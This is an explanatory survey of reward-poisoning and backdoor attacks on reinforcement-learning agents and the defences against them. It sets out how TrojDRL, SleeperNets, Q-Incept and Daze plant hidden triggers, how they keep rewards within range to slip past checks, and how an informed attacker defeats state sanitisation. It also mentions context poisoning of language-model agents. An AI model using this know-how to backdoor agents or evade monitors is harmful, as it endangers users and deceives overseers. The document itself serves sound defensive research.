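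Work on accidental delays suggests that giving the learner information about the delays could help. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller et al., 2020) studied agents whose observations and actions arrive late, as happens when a computer controls a flying robot over WiFi. SAC did little better than chance when it ignored the delays. Ramstedt and colleagues gave the learner the length of each delay and a list of its recent actions. Their own algorithm used this information to identify which rewards an action might have influenced, and it learned much better than SAC did with the same information.

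Matching also requires timestamps that the attacker cannot influence. If the software adds the timestamp only when it computes the reward, a hostile scheduler can make the timestamp later by postponing the computation. An attacker can also target the clock. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) built a small network like those in self-driving cars and connected a hostile computer to it. The computer advertised itself as having the best clock, so the others followed its time, as the standard protocol specifies. By repeatedly setting the time back by 0.2 seconds, it caused the system to combine camera images with laser scans from different moments, without altering any of the data.

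In a separate test on recorded drives, delaying the laser scans by one frame cut a detection model's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. These attacks targeted perception, but a learner that relied on the same clock could match rewards to the wrong steps. The researchers recommend using cryptographically signed timestamps from hardware clocks and comparing several independent time sources.

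### Checks that miss a delay and checks that might catch it

A range check could expose the false reward of −3.5 in MountainCar, but it could not expose a delay, because a late reward is always within the environment's limits. A digital signature that covers only the reward's value would also remain valid after a delay. If the attacker drops no rewards, the total and the average stay the same over a long run. Dropped rewards are easier to notice. In Pong, for instance, the rewards the agent receives would no longer add up to the final score.

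*ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) found the same weakness in AI agents that use language models to read reports from several tools. One model, Qwen3, had to choose between three tree-planting programmes. It never chose the programme favoured by an equity report when that report came first, but chose it in all 30 trials when the report came last. The reports were the same in both orders, so a check of their contents would have found nothing wrong. Moafi and Vashagh changed the order in replays and did not delay live tools.

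Checks on timing are more likely to detect delayed rewards. If every reward carries a sequence number, a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing. Sarkar and colleagues' check only requires each timestamp to be later than the last, so it would not detect the missing reward. Comparing the reward's timestamp with the state's would reveal a steady delay, and a monitor could flag a sudden increase in how long rewards take to arrive.

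Without trustworthy timestamps, a defender could compare the content of the data. In the lane-keeping example, software could recompute the reward from the car's recorded position and compare it with the one the learner received. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on cameras and laser scanners in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Their detector learns which images and scans belong together and looks for pairs that do not match. When an attack affected only one sensor, the detector scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When both sensors froze at once, it scored only 0.10 to 0.13, because the old images and scans still matched. A reward check could fail in the same way if an attacker delayed the state along with the reward, since the two would match each other but not the action.

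Another approach is to design learners that depend less on exact timing. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, developed an algorithm that keeps to one action per state for long stretches of training. Most late rewards then arrive while the agent is still taking the same action in that state, and only those that spill over into the next stretch count towards the wrong one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret after T steps is at most

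D · |S| · √(|A| · T) + d · (|S| · |A|)³

As before, D is the travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, while d is at most the longest delay. The delay affects only the second term, which does not grow with T. With five states, two actions and d = 8, that term is 8,000, which is large in a short run but negligible over millions of steps.

The guarantee requires that each reward carry a label identifying the state it came from and that the learner know d in advance. It also assumes that every reward eventually arrives and that the delays do not depend on what the agent has learned. It therefore covers a steady delay, but not an attacker who drops rewards or reads the learner's network to decide when to deliver them.

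## Planting hidden triggers through rewards

The Hopper agents that Xu and colleagues poisoned could not hop, which any test would have revealed. An attacker can avoid such obvious failures by planting a backdoor, so that the agent does its normal task well and misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears in its observations, such as a small pattern in the corner of a camera image. To plant the backdoor, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of the agent's training observations and changes the rewards at those steps so that the agent learns to respond to the trigger with a particular action. Once the agent is in use, the attacker can cause that action just by showing the agent the trigger.

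### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and a⁺ the action the attacker wants. Let π be the policy the agent would have learned without interference, and π⁺ the poisoned policy. The attacker then has two goals:

Attack success: maximise the average over s of π⁺(δ(s), a⁺)

Stealth: minimise the average over s of | V⁺(s) − V(s) |

The first average is the probability that the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger. V⁺(s) and V(s) are the total discounted rewards that the poisoned and clean policies earn from state s in the unaltered task. General poisoning attacks have no equivalent of the second goal, and attacks that lower overall performance aim for the opposite.

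If the second average is zero, the poisoned agent earns as much as a clean one from every normal state. An engineer who checks its scores over a thousand games will find nothing wrong, because the trigger never appears in those games. Running more games doesn't help, since the engineer would have to hit on the trigger by chance, and a 6 × 6 square of black or white pixels can hold about 69 billion patterns.

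### Fixed rewards for obeying the trigger

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted the first such backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents in *TrojDRL* (2019). They trained agents on six Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the value of states. The trigger was a small patch in the upper left corner of the screen. Whenever the attacker inserted it, the agent received a reward of +1 if it took the target action and −1 if it did not.

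In the targeted attacks, the attacker altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. One version changed only observations and rewards, while another also overrode the agent's actions at the poisoned steps, as a company that trains agents for others could do.

In Breakout, when the patch stayed on the screen, poisoned agents lost a life about 25 steps after it first appeared, and the two versions of the attack were equally effective. A normally trained agent lasted 723 steps on average with the same patch. Without the patch, the poisoned agents lasted 621 and 660 steps and the normal agent 613, a small difference given how much individual games varied. The patch did not disturb the normal agent, so the backdoor did not simply exploit an existing oversensitivity, as the perturbed images of Huang and colleagues did.

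### Rewards that depend on the agent's own returns

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that, for any fixed rewards of +c and −c, there are environments in which the agent ignores the trigger, and others in which it responds to the trigger but does its normal task badly.

The four rooms show the first problem. Suppose the trigger is a red light in room A and the attacker wants the agent to leave when it is on. With c = 1, leaving is worth 1 and walking forward is worth −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, so the attack works. But if the coin is worth 10 instead of 1, walking forward is worth −1 + 8.1 = 7.1, and the agent ignores the light. The attacker would need c to be greater than 4.05.

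Raising c can harm normal behaviour, because an agent that obeys the trigger earns a bonus of c whenever the trigger appears. Suppose two routes lead to the same reward of 1, but one passes through an extra state. If the trigger appears in a share β of states, the extra state adds an average bonus of βc, while the delay reduces the value of the final reward by a fraction 1 − γ. The agent takes the longer route whenever βc is larger than 1 − γ. With β = 0.5% and γ = 0.99, this happens once c exceeds 2.

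The same conflict appeared when Rathbun and colleagues trained agents to drive a racing car. With c = 5, a version of TrojDRL induced the target action only 18% of the time, and the agent kept 96% of its normal return. With c = 10, the success rate rose to 73%, but the agent kept only 27% of its return, so anyone who tested it would have noticed.

SleeperNets, their own attack, calculates a different reward for each poisoned step. When the agent moves from a triggered state to the next state s′, it receives

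1 − γ · V(s′) if it took the target action, and −γ · V(s′) otherwise

Here V(s′) is the return the agent's current policy will earn from s′ onwards. Subtracting it cancels all later rewards, so only the 1 for obeying remains. In room A with the coin worth 10, the agent receives −8.1 for walking forward past the red light and later gains 8.1 from the coin, for a total of 0, whereas leaving is worth 1. The result would be the same for a coin of any value.

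The attacker also adjusts the reward for the previous step, so that arriving in a triggered state is worth exactly as much as arriving in the same state without the trigger. The agent then has no reason to seek out triggers or avoid them.

Rathbun and colleagues used these two properties to prove that a policy is optimal under the altered rewards only if it always takes the target action in triggered states and is optimal for the original task in all other states. A learner that maximises its reward therefore achieves both of the attacker's goals. The theorem assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, that the attacker knows V exactly and that the learner finds an optimal policy.

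In practice, the attacker has to estimate V, but cannot do so during the step because the later rewards are not yet known. The attacker therefore waits until the episode ends, adds up the rewards that followed each step, and edits a random selection of steps before the agent trains on them. Rathbun and colleagues call this an "outer-loop" attack. The agent sees the trigger only in the records it learns from, not while it plays. The attacker must have broken into the computer where the agent trains, but needs no prior knowledge of the environment. The attack is adaptive because each change depends on the agent's current performance.

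Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on agents that learned with PPO in six environments. Besides two Atari games and the racing car, these were a car merging on a motorway (Highway Merge), a robot car that steers around obstacles (Safety Car) and Bitcoin trading. They compared it with TrojDRL and BadRL, an attack that uses a separately trained Q-network to find the states in which the target action does the most harm. The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the agent's normal return as a percentage of a clean agent's in brackets:

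| Environment | Steps poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% (99%) | 57% (91%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% (97%) | 87% (81%) | 71% (84%) |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% (97%) | 73% (27%) | 44% (98%) |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 39% (100%) |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% (100%) | 99.8% (98%) | 99% (84%) |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 47% (100%) |

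The attacker could save poison by pausing whenever the success rate reached 100%. In Breakout, this cut the share of poisoned steps to 0.001%.

The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets because Rathbun and colleagues, to compare the reward changes alone, used versions of the other attacks that could not override actions or optimise the trigger. They also report the best settings for each attack. In Car Racing, the success rate of SleeperNets ranged from 22% to 100% depending on the settings, so an attacker who couldn't test them in advance might do much worse. This variation does support the theory, because the success rate was 22% to 23% without the term −γ · V(s′) and 97% to 100% with the full term.

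### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

SleeperNets can need very large rewards to cancel the effect of future ones, which Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same three authors, shows how easily a defender could exploit this weakness. In Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the natural range would catch these without false alarms. Clipping, which moves any reward outside the range to the nearest limit, would remove most of their effect, and many learning programs already clip or rescale rewards for other reasons.

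In the paper's example mentioned earlier, where such limits defeat reward poisoning, the agent chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step forever, which is worth 9 with γ = 0.9. The other, the target action, ends the episode with no reward. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the target action's reward to at most 1 and cannot change the 9. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either, since this changes only how often the agent tries the action, not the reward it gets for it.

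The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, avoids the limit by falsifying the actions in the agent's records as well as the rewards. The attacker looks for a step where the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action led to the good outcome. In the example, the target action now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, more than the 9 for the alternative, although no reward is higher than 1.

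To find suitable steps, the attacker trains a DQN on the agent's own experience and uses it to estimate how much better or worse than usual each action was. The attacker relabels good actions as the target action and raises their reward to the highest value seen so far. If a bad action differs from the target action, the attacker keeps its label and lowers its reward to the lowest value seen, so that the agent associates ignoring the trigger with bad outcomes. The paper proves that an idealised version of this attack achieves both goals in any environment without leaving the reward range.

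The experiments limited all three attacks to rewards within the observed range. CAGE-2, listed in the table, is a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network.

| Environment | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
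| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

These agents learned with PPO, but the attack also worked on a DQN. With 0.5% of steps poisoned in Q*bert, it succeeded 93% of the time, and the agent's average score was 14,092, compared with 13,724 without poisoning. Relabelling the actions was essential, as the success rate in CAGE-2 stayed below 5% when the attacker left them unchanged.

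### What a range check stops and what remains

Enforcing the range as a defence adds almost no overhead and clearly works against some attacks. In Highway Merge, it cut the success rate of SleeperNets from 100% to 2%, even though the attacker could now poison twenty times as many steps.

Enforcing reward constraints stops earlier attacks only in some environments, although the paper's abstract says that these attacks "fail once the proper reward constraints are enforced". Enforcing the reward range made no difference in Breakout, and SleeperNets still succeeded 87% of the time in Safety Car. The paper suggests that single actions matter little in these two environments. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, so even a small false reward makes standing still the best choice. In Frogger, however, one wrong move can end the game. The range check therefore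 protects best where a single mistake does serious harm, but not where the target action does harm only if the agent repeats it.

The check cannot detect Q-Incept, because the attack's rewards all lie within the range. Even so, Q-Incept's success rate in Highway Merge was only 62%. The paper attributes this partly to the environment's rewards, which are all positive and so leave the attacker no way to penalise the agent. Agents also learn this task quickly, which gives the attacker little time to train its own network. When the researchers gave the attacker a fully trained network, the success rate rose to 93%, so the attacker's poor estimates had caused much of the shortfall.

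Q-Incept usually relabelled the action in about half of the steps it poisoned. A defender could look for these changes by comparing the training records with a separate log of what the agent actually did. The log would have to be on another machine, since an attacker who can edit the training records could probably edit a log stored beside them.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who supplies the simulator in which someone else trains a robot. This attacker can neither change the rewards nor see them, because many users compute them in their own software. Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it reports. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator discards the action and continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces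 its actions with random ones for a few steps. Random actions earn less than sensible ones in almost any task, so the agent learns to take the target action to keep control.

They call this attack Daze. In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1% of steps, it succeeded 92% to 99% of the time, and the poisoned agents did their normal task about as well as clean ones. SleeperNets and TrojDRL, which the researchers had adapted to continuous actions, succeeded at most 66% of the time in these tasks. Daze also succeeded at least 97% of the time in four Atari games. The researchers transferred two poisoned policies to physical robots. In one demonstration, a small wheeled robot normally waited at a crossing, but when it saw the trigger, it accelerated and crashed.

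A range check cannot detect Daze, because every reward is genuine. Daze also requires less access than SleeperNets or Q-Incept, since the attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's computer, but the victim does have to choose the attacker's simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that an attacker could disguise the random actions as domain randomisation, a standard technique in which simulators vary conditions to make agents more robust.

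### Finding and disarming the trigger

Defenders can also look for the backdoor in the finished agent. State sanitisation, a defence from 2022, learns from clean observations what normal ones look like, then removes anything unusual from each observation before the agent sees it. In the tests reported in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, this cut the success rate of Q-Incept in Q*bert to 18% while the agent continued to play well. But the defence left a smudge where the trigger had been. An attacker who knew about the defence could run it in advance and train the agent to respond to the smudge. Against an agent trained this way, no setting of the defence both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's score.

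Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look at the agent's actions instead of its observations. Two policies can earn the same score with different actions, and they found that backdoors shift an agent's action probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. At each step they measure

drift = ½ · Σ [ (p − μ) / σ ]²

The sum is over all actions. For each action, p is the agent's current probability of choosing it, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If the drift is unusually high for five steps in a row, the system begins to override the agent. At each step, with probability one half, it replaces the agent's action with the one most common at the same point in clean runs.

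In four Atari games, BehaviorGuard separated clean from poisoned agents with a score above 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. Yu and colleagues also tested it against an attack that, like Q-Incept, keeps its rewards within bounds. On a scale where 0 is the poisoned agent's performance and 1 is a clean agent's, BehaviorGuard reached 1.09, while BIRD and SHINE, two older defences that reconstruct the trigger and retrain the agent, reached 0.64 and 0.72. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes to set up and run, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and almost seven for SHINE.

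The method needs clean runs for comparison, which someone who downloads a finished agent may not have. The replacement actions also depend only on how much time has passed, not on what the agent sees. This was good enough for Atari games, but a car has to brake whenever a pedestrian appears. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who trains the agent to keep its drift low. Since an informed attacker defeated state sanitisation, the results so far are little evidence of how the defence would fare against one.

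*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger directly, without access to the agent's network or clean data. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries sequences of moves in a simulator and concentrates on the most promising ones, in this case those that make the agent lose the most reward. Many of the tests used backdoors that respond to an opponent's movements instead of a patch on the screen. In races between simulated humanoids, the search found a working trigger in 99.7% of trials, compared with 61% for an earlier method, PolicyCleanse. In a simulated wireless network, it found the best-hidden triggers 74% of the time, compared with 12% for PolicyCleanse. It reported no triggers in clean agents.

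When a known trigger appears during use, the system simulates several alternatives to the agent's next action and picks the one that gives the highest reward. In Breakout, this raised the poisoned agent's score from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 in clean games. In races between four-legged robots, however, the agent won only 31% of the time with this method, compared with 40% after retraining with PolicyCleanse.

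Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. By default, the search also relies on a loss of reward, so a backdoor whose target action seldom reduces reward would be harder to find. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results even with its official code, which makes comparisons with SHINE, including those in *BehaviorGuard*, less certain.

Neither defence has been tested against Daze, and a buyer who has only the attacker's simulator could not meet the requirements of either. BehaviorGuard would need clean runs from another source, and Plan2Cleanse would need a second simulator for its search.

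## Training a learner to withstand poisoned rewards

BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse deal with agents that have already learned from false rewards. A defender can also try to make the learner harder to mislead. Some researchers use the false rewards to estimate the true ones, while others train learners on poisoned rewards so that they learn to withstand them. Both approaches have worked in small experiments, but mostly against attackers who behave as the defender expected.

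### Working back to the true rewards

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves clues about the original ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, base a defence on these clues. Their attacker knows the task and wants the agent to adopt a target policy π†. The attacker replaces the true rewards R with the closest rewards R̂ under which π† beats every other policy by a margin ε:

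minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other policy π

The distance ‖R̂ − R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries in the reward table. A policy's score, ρ, is its total discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. ρ̂ is the same score calculated with the false rewards.

The agent does not learn step by step here. It receives the whole table of false rewards, along with the correct transition probabilities, and computes a policy from them. Without a defence it would choose π†. With the defence, it considers every reward function that the attacker would have turned into R̂, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

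maximise over π the minimum of ρ(π), over all R that the attack would turn into R̂

In the journal version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) give an example with a single state and seven actions. The attacker wants the agent to take action 4 and uses a margin of 1. Only three rewards need to change:

| Action | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 (target) | 3 | 8 |
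| 7 | 9 | 7 |

The other four actions are worth less than 7, so the attacker doesn't change them. Spreading the change over three rewards gives a distance of about 6.2, whereas raising action 4 alone to 11 would give 8.

The agent sees only the false rewards. Since the attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary, any action that trails action 4 by more than 1 must still have its true reward. Actions 1 and 7 trail by exactly 1, so the attacker may have lowered them by unknown amounts x and y. With this measure of distance, the smallest attack also raises the reward of the target, action 4, by the total amount it lowers the others. The true rewards must therefore be 7 + x for action 1, 7 + y for action 7 and 8 − x − y for action 4.

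If the agent always takes action 4, it could earn arbitrarily little, because x and y have no upper limit. If it chooses among the three actions with equal probability, its average reward is

[ (7 + x) + (7 + y) + (8 − x − y) ] / 3 = 22/3 ≈ 7.3

whatever x and y are. No other policy has a better worst case. To be safe against large values of x and y, the agent must take actions 1 and 7 each at least as often as action 4, and within that limit it does best to take action 4 as often as possible. It now loses 2.7 compared with the best action, instead of 7.

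When there are several states, the agent also has to consider how each action affects the states it visits later, but it can still find the best defence policy efficiently with linear programming. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the false ones. The agent can calculate its score under the false rewards, so it knows its minimum true score in advance. In a chain of four states, the target policy appeared to score 0.11 but really scored −0.42. The defence policy scored 0.03 under both sets of rewards, and the best possible score was 0.34.

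If actions have little influence on which states the agent visits, the defence also limits how much the agent loses compared with the best policy. Otherwise, the defence policy can do arbitrarily worse than the attacker's target policy under some true rewards. The guarantee still holds in these cases because the target policy earns even more under the true rewards than under the false ones.

### When the attacker does something else

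The agent usually doesn't know the attacker's margin, so it has to assume an upper limit. If an attack has taken place, a limit that is too high does no harm, because the agent can work out the margin from the false rewards, but one that is too low makes the defence useless. In the example, action 4 leads by 1, so an agent that assumed a margin of at most 0.5 would treat the rewards as untampered and take action 4 every time.

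A high limit reduces the agent's reward when there has been no attack. If the agent receives the true rewards, 10 for action 1 and 9 for action 7, but assumes a margin of up to 2, it suspects that an attack produced action 1's lead of 1. It therefore alternates between the two actions and earns 0.5 less on average than if it always chose action 1.

An attacker who knows the agent's limit can also choose a margin above it. In the example, if the limit is 2 and the margin is slightly above 2, the agent will treat the false rewards as true. The distance between the true and false rewards rises only from 6.2 to 7.0, as long as the other four actions are worth less than 6.6. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may choose their margin strategically but leave this problem to future work.

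The defence also depends on how the attacker measures cost. An attacker who minimises only the largest single change can make smaller changes elsewhere without raising the cost, so the agent can infer little from rewards that look unaltered, and in some tasks no guarantee is possible. If the agent knows only that the cost measure belongs to a broad family that includes the one above, it can still get a guarantee by avoiding the target policy's actions altogether. In the example, this would earn it at least 7. But finding the best worst-case policy for the whole family is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

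Many attackers in earlier sections do not minimise any such cost. Xu and colleagues' attacker, for instance, applies the same large penalty everywhere. The agent would then draw the wrong conclusions about the true rewards from the false ones.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on two small tasks with 9 and 18 states. It clearly improved on the target policy whenever the assumed limit was high enough. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the agent looks for actions that trail the target by exactly the same margin, and noise makes those margins differ. Allowing for small differences between the margins helped, but lowered the score when there was little noise. A learner that had to estimate its rewards from experience would face the same problem.

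### Learning how much to distrust the rewards

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023), the defender learns the margin from experience. The attacker and defender play many rounds, each with a new reward function. In each round, the attacker chooses a margin and poisons the rewards, while the defender guesses the margin and computes a policy. The attacker then sees the policy and how the defender makes its guesses, and adjusts the margin for the next round. The attacker's budget is unlimited.

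The defender, Exp3-DARP, gives each candidate margin a weight and picks one at random, favouring those with high weights. If the resulting policy scores well under the true rewards, the weight of that candidate rises. Regret here means the score lost compared with always using the single best guess. After T rounds with D candidates, it is at most of order

√(T · D · log D)

The average loss per round shrinks towards zero even though the attacker adapts. When an adversary also chooses the true rewards, no defence can make the regret grow more slowly than √T.

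If the true rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, does better. Its regret grows no faster than T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, against several common types of learning attacker. But after every round, the defender must see the complete true reward function and the attacker's probability of choosing each margin.

Nika and colleagues also prove that a defender who ignores the false rewards can suffer regret proportional to T. The true rewards can change every round, so past rounds may be a poor guide to the present one, and the false rewards are the only current information. A defender who uses the false rewards but does not know which of two methods the attacker is using can also suffer regret proportional to T.

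In one experiment, a task with nine states and two actions had 2⁹ = 512 possible policies. A learner that ignored the false rewards and chose among these policies by their past scores didn't begin to level off until late in the 10,000 rounds. Exp3-DARP chose among only 20 margins and settled much faster. Trusting the false rewards, or always guessing 0.5, led to steady losses.

Part of what the defender has to learn results from the set-up. In this version of the defence, the agent assumes that the margin exactly equals its guess, so guessing too high also reduces its reward. In the earlier version, an agent that was sure of an attack could set a high limit and have nothing left to learn.

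A bigger practical problem is that after every round, the defender must find out how well its policy did under the true rewards. If the attacker controls the channel that delivers rewards, the defender has to get this information elsewhere, such as from an independent audit.

### Poisoning an agent after training

Reward poisoning normally works only on agents that are still learning. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* examines an exception, the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which uses the kind of neural network behind modern language models. DPT chooses each action by reading its context, a record of its own past states, actions and rewards. It is trained on records from many tasks, labelled with the best action, and can then work out a new task from its context while its weights stay fixed. False rewards in the context mislead it just as they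 would mislead an ordinary learner during training.

The researchers argue that agents built on language models face a similar risk, since outsiders can insert text into their context through tools and documents. But the transformers in the bandit and grid experiments were tiny, with four layers, and received only states, actions and rewards as input.

Attackers in this study follow a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. At every step, the agent has a fixed probability, for example 40%, of receiving the attacker's reward instead of the true one. The agent cannot tell which it has received. The attacker tries to minimise the agent's true reward, but incurs a penalty if its changes exceed a budget.

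Most of the tests use bandit problems with five options. Each option's average reward lies between 0 and 1, individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the agent makes 500 choices. The budget is 3, using the same distance measure as Banihashem and colleagues. This is generous because an attacker can lower one option's reward by 2.1 and raise another's by the same amount, while their true averages can differ by at most 1.

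A non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to the rewards for each option. The adaptive attacker is another transformer, which takes the agent's past choices and the true rewards as input and outputs the rewards the agent will see.

### Training the agent and its attackers together

The researchers train the agent alongside 200 attackers, each assigned to a different task. In every round, the agent plays all the tasks while the attackers poison its rewards. The attackers then use reinforcement learning to become more damaging. The agent learns to predict the best action from its poisoned record. The researchers can train it this way because they built the tasks and know the best actions. They test the agent against attackers from separate training runs, which it has not met before.

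This training can work because the agent learns what typical tasks look like. If it has learned that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can discount an option that appears to be worth 2. A fixed change also leaves a recognisable pattern. If 40% of rewards are exposed and the change is −2, the rewards for an option form two clusters, and the larger one contains the true rewards. A learner that averages all the rewards would underestimate the option, but one that has seen many such attacks could learn to use the larger cluster. The researchers give a similar explanation in general terms, though they do not examine how the network makes the correction.

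The table shows the average regret over 500 choices when 40% of rewards were exposed. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, draws a plausible average reward for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. crUCB, which was designed for contaminated rewards, ignores the highest and lowest rewards from each option. The transformers faced attackers trained against the hardened transformers, and the two algorithms faced attackers trained against Thompson sampling.

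| Learner | No attack | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT trained against non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| DPT without this training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |

Training against non-adaptive attackers cut the regret they caused by almost two-thirds. It made no clear difference against an adaptive attacker, because the two regret figures, 88.1 and 97.9, each have an uncertainty of about 20. Training against adaptive attackers protected against both kinds, but regret without an attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3, with an uncertainty of 9 on the higher figure. Regret was also higher when 10% or 20% of rewards were exposed. Against non-adaptive attackers, this model's regret was two-thirds higher than that of the model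 trained against them, a difference the researchers describe as "quite small".

Training against learned attackers worked better than training against random changes. In another test with 40% of rewards exposed, an agent trained against random changes had a regret of about 40, compared with 24 for one trained against learned attackers and 60 for one trained against neither. The agent can also cope with somewhat stronger attacks than it saw in training. An agent trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3, only slightly more than an agent trained for that budget.

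The method requires correct answers during training. When the researchers replaced 30% of the best actions with the second-best, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. The tests also leave out an attacker who obtains a copy of the finished agent and trains against it. Such an attacker might do more damage than attackers trained against similar agents.

### When adaptivity helps an attacker

For Thompson sampling, the two kinds of attacker did about equal damage when 40% of rewards were exposed. The difference between 94.3 and 104.2 is well within the uncertainty. It was much larger when the attackers could change fewer rewards:

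| Share of rewards exposed | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.4 ± 1.6 | 91.0 ± 29.3 |
| 20% | 51.8 ± 3.6 | 91.6 ± 35.0 |
| 40% | 94.3 ± 4.8 | 104.2 ± 26.7 |

Much of this follows from arithmetic. An attacker who lowers one option's reward by 2.1 and raises another's by 2.1 in 40% of cases changes the gap between their averages by about 1.7. That is larger than the true difference between any two options, so a fixed change can reverse every ranking, and an attacker gains little by adapting. When only 10% of cases are exposed to the attacker, the gap changes by 0.42, which is often too little to reverse a ranking.

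An adaptive attacker can do more damage with the same number of changes by timing them well. Early on, Thompson sampling has seen only a few rewards from each option, and one very low reward from the best option can make it avoid that option for a long time. The researchers do not analyse what their adaptive attackers do, so this is only a likely explanation.

Making the attack adaptive nearly quadrupled the regret of the transformer trained for fixed changes, even at 40% exposure. This model had probably learned to correct for changes that stay the same, but an adaptive attacker can vary them. Adaptivity therefore helps the attacker when a fixed attack is too weak or the learner has learned to resist it. On Zhang and colleagues' five-state chain, it also let the attacker lead the agent to remote states.

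### Results in grid worlds

The researchers also tested the training on a grid of 25 squares, against non-adaptive attackers only. Two squares give rewards of 1 and 2 for every step the agent spends there. The attacker can raise or lower the reward in any square by 1, within a budget. In one training run, the attacker raised the reward of the better square from 2 to 3. The transformer had never seen a reward of 3, and it settled in a square with a low reward. After the next round of training, it ignored the change.

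With 40% of rewards exposed, the ordinary transformer's total reward fell from 307 without an attack to 144 against its own attackers. The hardened transformer's fell only from 267 to 242, although hardening had lowered its score in normal conditions. Natural policy gradient, an older algorithm, scored 229 under attack without any special training, but needed 100 practice episodes in each new grid. In a 3D environment that the agent sees as small images, the hardened transformer scored 105 against its own attackers, compared with 70 for the ordinary one.

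### Filtering rewards in a wireless controller

Such training requires many simulated tasks with known answers. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) tried a much simpler defence on a simulated wireless network. The network has a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a building-mounted panel whose elements redirect radio signals around obstacles. A SAC agent controls the panel and the transmitter's beam. Its reward is the users' combined data rate, minus a penalty for attempting to amplify signals when the panel lacks the energy.

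The attacker waits until the agent's recent rewards exceed a threshold, then reverses the reward's sign or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. This makes the attack adaptive and teaches the agent that its best settings are bad. A lower threshold did more damage because the attacker interfered more often. With a high threshold of 1.8, scaling the rewards down hurt the agent more than reversing them. Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute this to how steadily scaling devalues good actions.

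Their defence records the first ten rewards, which it treats as genuine, and calculates their mean and standard deviation. It then clips every reward to the range from −2 to 2 and discards any that lies more than two standard deviations from the mean of the rewards it has recently accepted. The agent doesn't learn from steps whose rewards were discarded. These calculations need little enough computation for a controller that has to respond in real time.

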